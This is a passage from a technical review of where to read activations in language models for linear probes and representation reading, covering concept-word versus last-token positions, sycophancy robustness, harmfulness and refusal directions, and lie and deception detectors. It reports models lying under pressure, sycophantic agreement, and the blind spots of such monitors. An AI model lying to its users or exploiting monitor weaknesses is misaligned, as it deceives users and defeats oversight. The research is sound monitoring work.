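*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes earlier evidence that, in the early layers, the last token of a split word "erases" information about the tokens before it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) studied this erasure in Llama-2-7b and other models by training linear classifiers to recover nearby tokens from an activation.

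All of this work is about which piece best represents the word. A reading vector should come from the piece that contains the most information about the stimulus, which may be a different one.

Averaging the activations of a word's pieces avoids having to choose one piece. Because the dot product is linear, the mean activation's score along any fixed direction v is the mean of the pieces' scores. If "truth", "ful" and "ness" score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, their mean activation scores 0.8. Averaging helps when the pieces contain the same signal with different noise, but it hurts when one piece contains little signal. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) warns that averaging the vectors of separate tokens gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same result. This matters little here because the template fixes the word and the order of its pieces. Zou and colleagues do not report separate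 results for the mean.

*From Associations to Activations* (2026) locates the last occurrence of a word by its character positions and averages the activations of every token that overlaps it. In the general LAT template, and in the ones for happiness and TruthfulQA, the last occurrence is the mention after the stimulus. But many of Zou and colleagues' other templates do not repeat the concept word there. The one for ARC, a set of school science questions, opens with "Consider the correctness of the answer" and ends with "being correct is". A search for "correctness" would return the opening mention, which comes before the stimulus and so has the same activation for every stimulus.

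### Accuracy when the prompt contains a misleading opinion

Language models tend to agree with users' opinions, which is known as sycophancy. To test whether sycophancy affects reading vectors, Zou and colleagues found the vectors with neutral prompts and then applied them to prompts that contained an opinion. They print the version for the verbal rating, in which the user suggests a rating such as "Very high" and then adds "but I'm curious to hear what you think". Because the suggested rating is random, it is sometimes right, so the average loss of accuracy understates the effect of a wrong opinion.

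The table gives percent accuracy on neutral prompts, followed by accuracy with the opinion. Each figure is a mean over 15 runs. For TruthfulQA, the reading vector comes from ARC.

| Dataset | Token (reported position) | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | last token (−1) | 79.2 → 67.8 | 80.4 → 71.7 | 79.4 → 73.5 |
| Utility | "happiness" (−6) | 76.5 → 74.6 | 78.6 → 76.9 | 79.6 → 79.1 |
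| ARC | last token (−1) | 56.4 → 42.4 | 66.2 → 49.6 | 77.2 → 59.8 |
| ARC | "ness" (−6) | 49.5 → 37.9 | 60.0 → 49.0 | 71.9 → 51.3 |
| ARC | "ful" (−7) | 53.3 → 48.6 | 57.7 → 54.0 | 70.8 → 60.6 |
| ARC | "truth" (−8) | 49.1 → 44.1 | 58.7 → 53.1 | 70.6 → 59.7 |
| TruthfulQA | last token (−1) | 53.9 → 37.9 | 49.7 → 37.8 | 64.3 → 58.1 |
| TruthfulQA | "ness" (−6) | 43.9 → 43.6 | 44.1 → 39.0 | 61.8 → 49.9 |
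| TruthfulQA | "ful" (−7) | 52.4 → 51.8 | 50.6 → 50.6 | 60.4 → 56.6 |
| TruthfulQA | "truth" (−8) | 52.0 → 49.2 | 56.8 → 56.2 | 69.5 → 63.1 |

The pattern is clearest on Utility. With the 7B model, the opinion lowered the score at the last token by 11.4 percentage points and the score at "happiness" by only 1.9. The score at "happiness" was 2.7 points lower than at the last token without the opinion, but 6.8 points higher with it.

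Across the three datasets, the table allows 21 comparisons between a concept-name token and the last token of the same model. The last token was more accurate in 17 of them on neutral prompts. When the prompt included the opinion, the concept-name token was more accurate in 15, and its accuracy fell by fewer points in 18.

Most of the exceptions involve "ness", which was the least reliable of the three pieces, although research on word assembly would suggest reading there. On ARC with the 70B model, accuracy at "ness" fell from 71.9% to 51.3%, a loss of 20.6 points, compared with 17.4 at the last token. On TruthfulQA, the same model lost 11.9 points at "ness" and 6.2 at the last token. With the opinion in the prompt, reading at "ness" was also less accurate than reading at the last token on ARC for all three model sizes.

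The token "truth" did much better, losing fewer points than the last token in five of six cases. In the sixth, it lost 0.2 points more but was still 5 points more accurate. The token "ful" usually lost even less, but a researcher would have had little reason to pick it in advance.

Differences of one or two points mean little here. Zou and colleagues report what appears to be the same experiment elsewhere in their paper, using the last token on neutral TruthfulQA prompts and vectors from ARC. Accuracy there was 55.0%, 49.6% and 65.9%, which differs from the figures above by up to 1.6 points. Individual runs also varied, with standard deviations of about 4 points.

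On Utility, the opinion reduced the accuracy of the 7B model's own verbal rating from 80.3% to 57.7%, about twice the loss at the last token. But LAT at the last token was not always more robust than the verbal rating, although Zou and colleagues conclude that LAT is more robust than the model's answers. On ARC with the 70B model, accuracy fell by 17.4 points at the last token and 12.7 points for the verbal rating. On TruthfulQA with the 7B model, the losses were 16.0 and 4.9 points, although the rating started at only 32.2% and had less room to fall. Zou and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with a plot of results from the concept token.

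### Which tokens the reported positions refer to

The comparison depends on whether positions −6 to −8 fall on the concept word. The following counts run backwards through the printed templates, with one token per word except "truthfulness", which has three.

| Template | Reported position | Intended token | If the prompt ends at "is" | If one more token follows "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −6 | happiness | The | happiness |
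| TruthfulQA | −6 | ness | ful | ness |
| TruthfulQA | −7 | ful | truth | ful |
| TruthfulQA | −8 | truth | of | truth |
| ARC | −6 | ness | of | the |
| ARC | −7 | ful | probability | of |
| ARC | −8 | truth | The | probability |

With the extra token, the Utility and TruthfulQA labels are right. The printed ARC template cannot match the labels with or without the extra token, because it does not contain "truthfulness". Zou and colleagues used a verbal-rating prompt about truthfulness on both datasets, so they probably also used the TruthfulQA wording for ARC in this experiment, which would make all the labels right.

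If there was no extra token, the robust result on Utility was read at "The", which comes before the closing "happiness". If there was an extra token, it is at position −1 rather than "is". A trailing space could make the last token a worse place to read the concept, because Llama 2 normally predicts a word together with the space before it and would rarely have seen a prompt that ends in a separate space.

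Zou and colleagues also report no control results for other words in the closing question, such as "amount" or "scenario". Any template token between the stimulus and the answer might be equally robust, whether or not it names the concept.

### Whether later tokens absorb the opinion

A natural explanation for these results is that the model takes in the user's suggestion as it prepares its answer, so the suggestion affects the last token more than earlier ones.

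The opinion must have come before the closing "truthfulness" in the LAT prompt. Under causal attention, an opinion placed after that word could not have changed the activations there, so accuracy at "ness" could not have fallen by 20 points. Zou and colleagues do not print the LAT prompt with the opinion in it, but in their verbal-rating prompt the opinion comes before the scenario.

Research on sycophancy shows that a user's opinion affects the activations at the last token. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for the four options. The model's preferences in the two conditions diverged at around layers 16 to 19 of 32.

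Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found an earlier effect in the same model. They took questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when the prompt included a wrong opinion. For each layer, they copied the last token's activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. Copying began to help around layer 12. In a comparison where they swapped the letters of two answer options without stating any opinion, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. The opinion therefore reaches the last token about five layers before the answer becomes readable.

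A small group of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, moves the opinion there. When Chen and colleagues switched off a few of these heads, the model agreed with wrong opinions much less often and answered ordinary questions almost as well as before. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described an answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads do more than copy a letter or word from the prompt.

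These results support only half of the explanation. Chen and colleagues changed activations only at the last token, so they did not test whether earlier template words contain less of the opinion. If those words do contain less, the losses in the 2023 table should be largest at the last token. This is true of the 7B and 13B models on every dataset, but the 70B model lost the most at "ness" on both ARC and TruthfulQA.

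Alternatively, the opinion may be just as present at the concept word, but in a direction that the reading vector does not capture. If the reading vector at the last token is partly aligned with the answer the model is about to give, an opinion that shifts the answer also shifts the score. At the concept word, the next token is always the same, so PCA is less likely to find a vector aligned with the answer.

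Training a classifier to recover the suggested rating from each token would help decide between these explanations. If it worked as well at "happiness" as at "is", the concept word would also contain the opinion. A supervised classifier could then learn to rely on the opinion there whenever opinions and labels matched in its training data.

### Encoders and newer models

Zou and colleagues also read at the concept word, at its first mention, to get their average of 82% with the encoder DeBERTa. They compared LAT there with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method that finds a truth direction without labels by requiring consistent scores for a statement and its negation.

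| Task | CCS | LAT at the concept word |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61% | 90% |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 82% | 90% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 67% | 77% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 68% | 70% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 52% | 70% |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 86% | 97% |

LAT scored higher on all six tasks, by 13 points on average. But the comparison changes the method and the template along with the position, and doesn't test LAT at any other position. It shows that reading at the concept word can work well in an encoder, but not that this is the best position. This version of DeBERTa had also been trained on sentence implication, which RTE tests.

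No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between the concept word and the last token on models from 2025 or 2026. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) came closest in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They used a LAT template ending in "The amount of correctness in the code is" with four older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the last token with an average over the response, but did not test reading at the word "correctness". Of the two programming benchmarks, the average did better on BigCodeBench and the last token did better on HumanEval. When they used the template both to find and to test the direction on BigCodeBench, the two choices were within 2.5 points of each other for every model.

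*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares token positions in the more recent Llama-3.3-70B, but only within the model's response. Directions read at the final token agreed best across datasets, with a cosine similarity of 0.68. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which tracks how concepts form across layers, reads the final token by default and lists the lack of tests at other positions as a limitation.

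## Reading at the markers that open the assistant's turn

When a researcher sends a stimulus template to a chat model as a user message, the input format adds markers after it. The last token is then often a chat delimiter instead of a word such as "is", and the model's reply begins right after it.

### The marker in the 2023 templates

Zou and colleagues put a placeholder for the assistant marker in their templates and replaced it with each model's own marker. The placeholder does not always come at the end of the template.

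| Concept | Text after the stimulus | Last token | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, probability, risk | an unfinished sentence about the concept | "is" | an amount |
| Happiness | the marker, then "The happiness of the scenario is" | "is" | an amount, inside its own reply |
| Bias | "The probability of the scenario being biased is", then the marker | marker | the first word of a reply |
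| Morality, power, emotions | the marker | marker | the first word of a reply |

The happiness template begins the assistant's reply, so the model has to finish a sentence about happiness. The bias template leaves the sentence unfinished in the user's turn, so the model can complete it, comment on it or decline. Zou and colleagues show that safety training can lead a chat model to decline requests that touch on bias. A difference between two activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn may therefore reflect an upcoming refusal as well as the amount of bias.

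The templates for morality, power and emotions don't end with a question. They name the concept only before the stimulus, as in "Consider the amount of power in the following scenario". Activations there are the same for every stimulus, so the marker is the only part of the template worth reading. But the model may be able to predict the first word of its reply without computing the amount of power at the marker. Asking for "Yes" or "No" before the marker, as Tillman and Mossing did, makes the first word depend on the concept.

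Zou and colleagues did not compare different placements of the marker on the same stimuli, so their accuracies for morality and power don't show whether ending at the marker helped or hurt.

### How chat formats move the last token

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) list the markers of several open models. The table describes these markers in words and adds the line breaks from the developers' published templates.

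| Model | Between the user's text and the reply | Tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | a closing instruction tag | 4 | the tag's closing bracket |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | end of turn, start of header, "assistant", end of header, blank line | 5 | blank line |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | end of turn, line break, start of turn, "assistant", line break | 5 | line break |
| Gemma 2 | end of turn, line break, start of turn, "model", line break | 5 | line break |
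| Qwen3, thinking switched off | the same as Qwen2.5, then an empty thinking block and a blank line | 9 | blank line |

The same index can therefore point to different tokens in different models. Position −5 is the end-of-turn token in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. In Llama 2 it is the last token of the user's text, and in Qwen3 with thinking switched off it is the line break after "assistant".

Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers. When the user switches this off, the template inserts an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to the answer. When thinking is on, the prompt ends after "assistant" and a line break, and the model nearly always opens a thinking block next, whatever the user wrote. The last token of the prompt then probably contains less about the answer, because what follows it is nearly fixed, as at the closing "honesty". A reading vector found with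 thinking off may therefore fail with thinking on, even on the same question and stimulus.

Researchers also use similar names for different markers. Zhao and colleagues' "post-instruction" position is the last token before the reply, while "t_post" in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* is the end-of-turn token. In Llama 3.1, the two positions are four tokens apart.

### What the markers can hold

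The four tokens after Llama 3's end-of-turn token are the same in every conversation. The model can predict them without using the user's text, so its middle layers can compute other things at these positions.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found such work in Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model to lie and asked for the capital of Australia, then converted the activations at each layer into word predictions by applying the step that normally follows only the final layer. At the markers, the intermediate and late layers favoured wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The prediction changed to the correct next marker only at the final layer.

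To check that these activations matter, Huan and colleagues switched off parts of the model and measured how well it still lied, averaged over 200 examples. Switching off the feed-forward blocks at the markers in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. The markers took in information from the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and from the instruction to lie at layers 11 to 12. The last token then took in information from the markers at around layer 13. The markers in layers 10 to 15 are therefore worth trying for detecting an instructed lie before the reply.

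The same interventions did not produce this pattern when the model answered truthfully. A direction found at the markers may therefore capture the extra work of making up an answer, which an honest mistake would not involve. Huan and colleagues also explicitly told the model to lie in these experiments, so the activations at the markers could simply reflect that instruction.

The last marker can also select the parts of a text relevant to a question. In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) gave six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families a text followed by one of two questions. For a customer's message, for example, the questions were what the customer feels and what the customer needs. Because the question came after the text, it could change only how later tokens attended to the text.

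Luo and Chatziafratis measured the attention from the last position before the reply. The question had almost no effect on this attention in roughly the first half of the layers. The effect grew between 40% and 70% of the model's depth and shrank again at the final layer. In the base versions of the models, which have had no instruction tuning, the question had far less effect at every layer.

This is a reason to avoid early layers when reading at the last marker, because the activations there do not yet single out the subject of the question. It also suggests that templates ending in a marker suit chat models better than base models. A base model may do better with a template that ends in an unfinished sentence, since ordinary text also contains unfinished sentences.

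### Harmfulness at the end of the instruction, refusal at the last marker

Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones. A direction that separates these two groups could therefore represent either the harmfulness of the instruction or the coming refusal. To distinguish between these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues used harmful instructions that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

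They studied Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at two positions: the last token of the instruction and the last marker before the reply. With causal attention, both positions can reflect the whole instruction. The prompts contained no question about harm, so they are not stimulus templates, but they end at the same token as a template that closes with a marker.

For each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and those of answered harmless ones. They then scored each exception by the average it resembled more:

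s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful instructions.

| Exception | At the last token of the instruction | At the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | closer to refused harmful | closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | closer to answered harmless | closer to refused harmful |

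In all three models, the exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction. At the last marker, they grouped by what the model was about to do, a pattern that appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the tokens in between and the two tokens before the end of the instruction, averaging the scores over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all three models. The pattern failed in at least one model even at the tokens immediately before and after it.

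Subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones gives a direction at each of the two positions. In Llama 2, these directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A researcher who compares harmful and harmless examples and labels the resulting direction "harmfulness" may therefore have found a direction for refusal, depending on which of the two nearby tokens the activations came from.

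Zhao and colleagues also tested what the directions represent. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the direction from the end of the instruction to the activations made Qwen2 switch from "No", the correct answer, to "Certainly", as if it judged the instruction harmful. Adding the direction from the last marker generally left the answer at "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal.

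The earlier position also distinguished better between kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories. For the refusal directions, the figure was 0.89. A monitor meant to identify the kind of harm in a text would lose much of that information if it read at the last marker.

### The word that ends the instruction

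Reading at the last token of the instruction has a weakness because that token, unlike the markers, changes from prompt to prompt. It may be a question mark, a full stop or an ordinary word, and its activation partly reflects which one it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the harm scores read there.

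This could account for part of Zhao and colleagues' result. Their harmless but refused instructions came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. The XSTest questions that the model answered also went into the group of answered harmless instructions. If many instructions in that group end in a question mark and the harmful instructions do not, the refused questions will look harmless at that position regardless of how the model represents their content. The experiment with "Certainly" and "No" is evidence against punctuation as the full explanation, since a direction for question marks should not make a model classify an instruction as harmful.

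Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every stimulus the same ending. A template that adds a fixed question after the stimulus does this automatically, as long as the researcher reads at a token in the question or at a marker.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the earlier position. It averages s(h) over all layers and flags an instruction if the result is positive. They needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set it up. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to recognize unsafe text. The table gives the share of exceptions that each detector classified correctly.

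| Model that supplies the activations | Harmless but refused: detector / Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but answered: detector / Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% / 84.4% | 93.9% / 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% / 50.0% | 59.3% / 37.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% / 50.0% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

The detector did well on harmless instructions, but with Llama 3 and Qwen2 it missed over 40% of the harmful ones that the model had answered. It also did poorly on unfamiliar data from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. It found 34.0% of the unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama 3, while Llama Guard 3 found 47.2%. With Llama 2 it found 72.7%, but classified only 35.3% of the safe messages correctly.

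On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the detector with Qwen2 at first recognized 34.2% of the harassment examples. After Zhao and colleagues added a few examples from the same dataset to its training data, such as 50 for a category, it recognized 94.7%. Much of the weakness therefore came from the narrow training examples rather than the position. Zhao and colleagues do not report results for the same detector at the last marker, so we can't tell from these figures how much accuracy the earlier position adds.

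### Differences between layers and models

How much the two directions differ also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. It found a similar structure in five model families.

This need not conflict with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who separated harmfulness from refusal in the middle layers (9 to 20). Two positions can have similar directions and still score the same prompt differently, because the score also depends on the activation at each position. For example, an instruction that the model wrongly refuses can score low at its last token and high at the last marker along the same direction.

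The best marker also seems to differ between models of the same family. Arditi et al. (2024), who introduced the refusal direction, selected a position and layer separately for each model.

| Model | Selected position | Token | Selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −1 | blank line before the reply | 12 of 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | −5 | end of the user's turn | 37 of 80 |

Both models use the same format, so the difference does not come from the template. In the larger model, the selected token comes right after the instruction and before the word "assistant". It is one token away from where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have tested whether a direction read at the selected token in the 70B model represents the coming refusal, the harmfulness of the instruction or a mixture of the two.

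The smaller model's refusal direction may also contain a good deal of harmfulness, because its selected layer matches the one where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions closest to each other in the newer Llama 3.1.

These two choices are weak evidence for a general rule. Arditi and colleagues selected the directions by their effect on the model's behaviour, not by how accurately they classify texts, and another marker may have done nearly as well. But the two choices do show that a researcher should test a position before copying it from one model to another.

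### Emotions before the reply begins

The activation just before the reply can also encode the reply's tone. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on. To get a direction for each emotion, they subtracted the average over all emotions from the average for that emotion. They also removed components that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

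To separate the user's emotion from the tone of the reply, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages where the two should differ. In one, a user reports that their boss fired them after fifteen years. They compared the emotion scores at the punctuation that ends the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant" (the last token before the reply in their prompts), and averaged over the first 20 tokens of the reply.

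| Position | Correlation with the average over the reply |
|---|---|
| Punctuation at the end of the user's message | 0.59 |
| Colon after "Assistant" | 0.87 |

Scores at the colon account for about 76% of the variance in the reply's scores, and scores at the punctuation for about 35% (the squared correlations). The scores at the two earlier positions correlated at only 0.11, so they contain different information. For this purpose, one activation at the colon was a good substitute for averaging over the start of the reply.

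However, eight messages is a small sample, and some of the correlation may come from what all the replies have in common. The score for "loving" rose at the colon for every message, whatever the user felt. If all the replies are somewhat caring, the score at the colon will match them on that emotion even if it carries no information about the particular message. Twenty tokens also cover only the opening of a typical reply, the part that depends most directly on the colon.

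Another experiment gives better evidence that the score at the colon reflects the specific message. A user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The two versions of the message differ only in the first digit of the dose, which is 1,000 mg in one and 8,000 mg in the other. In the late layers, the higher dose raised the score for "terrified", and the difference was largest at the colon. The user sounds cheerful in both versions, so the score at the colon reflected the danger of the dose and the kind of reply it calls for.

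With stimulus templates, a score at the assistant marker may therefore not measure the stimulus. In Zou and colleagues' emotion template, for example, the activation may reflect the sympathy of the coming reply as well as the sadness of the scenario. LAT with random pairs cannot separate the two when sad scenarios always prompt sympathetic replies. Asking for a single neutral word in reply, such as a number, should reduce the overlap.

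The marker is a better place to read when the goal is to study the reply itself. For example, *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) uses activations from the prompt to predict properties of the whole reply, such as its length, before the model starts writing.

### Personas, deception and averages over the reply

To detect personality traits, researchers often take the direction from the reply instead. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) averages activations over the reply to obtain directions for 53 traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes separate directions from the last prompt token, the average over the prompt and the average over the reply, but uses only the reply average in its experiments.

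Chua and colleagues compared harmfulness and refusal directions taken from the prompt with directions computed from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two harmfulness directions were similar, and so were the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular to each other. At layer 12, all four directions were close together. In the late layer, reading before the reply gave roughly the same two concepts as averaging over it, as long as each prompt direction came from its own token.

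In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear classifiers on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether the system prompt had instructed the model to be honest or deceptive. The model's reply was the same factual statement in both cases. The classifiers used either the markers alone or one of four selections from the reply, such as its first five tokens or all but its last five.

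Natarajan and colleagues then measured how much each choice contributed to the differences in AUROC on other deception datasets.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the honest and deceptive system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These are shares of the variance, so they depend on how much the other choices matter. If the AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.10 across all classifiers, a share of 0.6% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.008 between token selections, which is also small in absolute terms.

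Causal attention would lead us to expect this. The system prompt's instruction to deceive comes before the markers and the reply, so all of their tokens can reflect it. Zhao and colleagues' two positions differ much more because the decision to refuse forms only after the instruction ends. Token choice may also matter more when the decision to deceive forms partway through a reply, since the markers before the reply could not reflect it.

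## Using a template-derived direction on text without the template

A monitor often has to read free text, such as a reply that a model is still writing. A researcher who has a reading vector from a stimulus template could apply it directly to that text. This would avoid running the model a second time on the text wrapped in the template, and would give a score for every token instead of one for the whole text.

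### Keeping the template or dropping it

Researchers use the word "transfer" for two different tests of a reading vector. In one, they wrap new text in the same template and read the same token, so the model still has the same question to answer there. Zou and colleagues did this when they found a truthfulness vector on ARC and applied it to TruthfulQA. Tillman and Mossing did it when they tried their prompted classifiers on other languages and chat formats.

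The other test applies the vector to free text without the template, so the score comes from a token where the model has not been asked about the concept. A vector that does well with the template can fail this test.

Tillman and Mossing compared texts with and without a question, but they trained a new classifier for each form. This kind of comparison shows whether text without the question contains information about the concept, but not whether the direction derived from the template captures it.

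The closest published result for a concept template comes from Zou and colleagues, who found that accuracy dropped when they gave the model utility scenarios without the template. Their description doesn't make clear whether they reused the vector from the templated scenarios or found a new one. If they reused it, the drop measures a failure of transfer, but if they found a new one, it shows that scenarios without the template are harder to read even with a direction derived from them.

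### Why a vector can fail at another token

Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers, and that v = (1, 0) is the reading vector found at the token "is". The table gives invented averages for honest and dishonest statements.

| Token | Honest | Dishonest | Average scores v·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is", with the template | (6, 1) | (4, 1) | 6 and 4 |
| final full stop, without the template | (2, 4) | (1, 0) | 2 and 1 |

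At "is", the average score over both classes is 5, and a threshold of 5 separates them. At the full stop, the average is 1.5. Changing the token therefore lowers the average score by 3.5, which is more than the difference between honest and dishonest text (2 at "is" and 1 at the full stop). With the old threshold, the monitor would classify every free text as dishonest.

A new threshold of 1.5 would repair this. AUROC would not reveal the problem in the first place, because it ignores the threshold.

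Changing the threshold can't correct for a change in the direction that separates honest from dishonest statements. At the full stop, the two differ by (1, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with v. Projecting onto v keeps 1 unit of this difference, out of a length of about 4.1. If individual scores vary by several units for other reasons, v will separate the two kinds of statement poorly, even though a direction found at the full stop might work well.

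Scoring every token adds another difficulty because the average score differs between kinds of words. Suppose the score averages 3 at names and 1 at other words, and honesty adds 0.5 to both. An honest sentence without a name then has a maximum of about 1.5, and a dishonest sentence with a name has a maximum of about 3. A monitor that keeps the highest score would rate the dishonest sentence as more honest. With a template, LAT avoids this because it always reads the same word.

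Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, and experiments with them suggest that such changes in direction are common. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computed vectors from the same datasets with different types of prompt. Some prompts stopped just before the answer, such as "A" or "Yes", and others included it. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 and were highest for prompts of similar form. One reason is that a model needs different computations to produce an answer than to produce the token after it. It also needs different computations at the closing "is" than at a word in the middle of a free text.

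A direction from the position where the answer forms may also lose accuracy sooner when developers change the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved linear classifiers between base models and their post-trained versions and measured the loss in d′, the number of standard deviations between the average scores of two classes. (For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 and a d′ of 1 to 0.76.) The loss at the last prompt token grew with depth. In the upper third of the layers, it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 on texts labelled by authorship and 0.5 to 1.1 on other judgments, with one exception. The classifiers still partly worked, so post-training had reorganized the representation at this position rather than replaced it.

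### Function templates

In 2023, Zou and colleagues monitored free text with vectors from function templates rather than the concept template. A function template contains an instruction to behave in one way or the opposite way, followed by a response. For honesty, the user's turn reads "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same with "a dishonest person". The assistant's turn contains the same statement in both versions.

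| | Concept template | Function template |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the two activations | the stimulus | the instruction |
| Tokens that supply activations | one, by default the last | every token of the response |
| Use in 2023 | judging statements and scenarios | monitoring replies token by token |

For the k-th token of a response, the method computes

D(k) = h(k, honest instruction) − h(k, dishonest instruction).

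A response of 12 tokens gives 12 such differences, and PCA runs on the differences from all the responses together. At each k, both activations belong to the same word, preceded by the same words of the statement, so the effects of the word and its position largely cancel, leaving the effect of the instruction. The resulting vector has to fit many different words, so it is better suited to scoring a whole reply than a vector from "is" alone.

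However, the monitored reply has no instruction to be honest or dishonest before it, so a function template removes the mismatch between tokens but not between prompts. The method works on ordinary replies only if lying without such an instruction produces activations similar to those produced after reading "Pretend you're a dishonest person".

For the honesty vector, Zou and colleagues paired instructions to be honest or dishonest with responses that were true statements in both cases. The vector correctly classified which kind of instruction was given in over 90% of held-out examples. This is good evidence that the vector generalizes to new statements, but the accuracy doesn't measure how well it detects lies, because none of the responses were false.

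They then applied the vector to Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, without any instruction about honesty. One prompt casts the model as someone who has copied a friend's homework and asks what it would tell the teacher. The model answers that it would admit the copying. The other casts it as a killer who wants to avoid getting caught and asks what it would tell the police, and the model answers that it would claim self-defence. The dishonesty scores over the first 40 tokens of the reply were visibly higher in the second scenario. But the scenarios differ in much besides honesty, and two replies can't show which difference raised the scores.

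Their lie detector adds up the negated honesty scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. They tested it on a story in which a student with a D− has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and now has to report the grade. The model first answered truthfully. When the user added that the student couldn't afford a bad grade, the model gave the grade as a B+, and the detector's score was higher than for the truthful answer.

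The detector also gave some signal at the grade in the truthful answer. The model assigned 39.8% probability to "D" there, but also 37.3% to "C" and over 11% each to "A" and "B". Zou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model might have lied.

The same detector's score rose where the model was only discussing lying, for instance where it mentioned the temptation to claim a better grade and where it wrote that a B+ would not look suspicious. The detector therefore responds to the subject of lying as well as to lies. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Levy, which similarly found that classifiers based on this work caught most lies but also flagged harmless tasks such as writing science fiction.

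For morality and power, Zou and colleagues found concept vectors useful for tracking the model's judgment of a scenario, and function vectors better for tracking its own inclination to act immorally or seek power. They support this with examples rather than accuracy figures. The immorality and power scores from the function vectors both rose when Vicuna's output raised the option of threatening children with a gun for money. The immorality score also rose at "use the gun" in a harmless reply, perhaps because the phrase often appears with immoral acts. They conclude that the score may not reliably track intent.

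These false alarms occur because the contribution of the word "gun" stays in the score. During training, the function template cancels the contribution of the word at each token by subtracting the same text with the opposite instruction, but a monitored reply has no such counterpart to subtract.

### A direction fitted at the last token and applied to every token

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much accuracy a direction loses when only the tokens change. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on text without a template or chat markers. For truthfulness, the texts were TruthfulQA questions with true or false answers. For sentiment, they were the first 120 words of positive and negative Yelp reviews.

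They found each direction from the activations at the last token of the text, with the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

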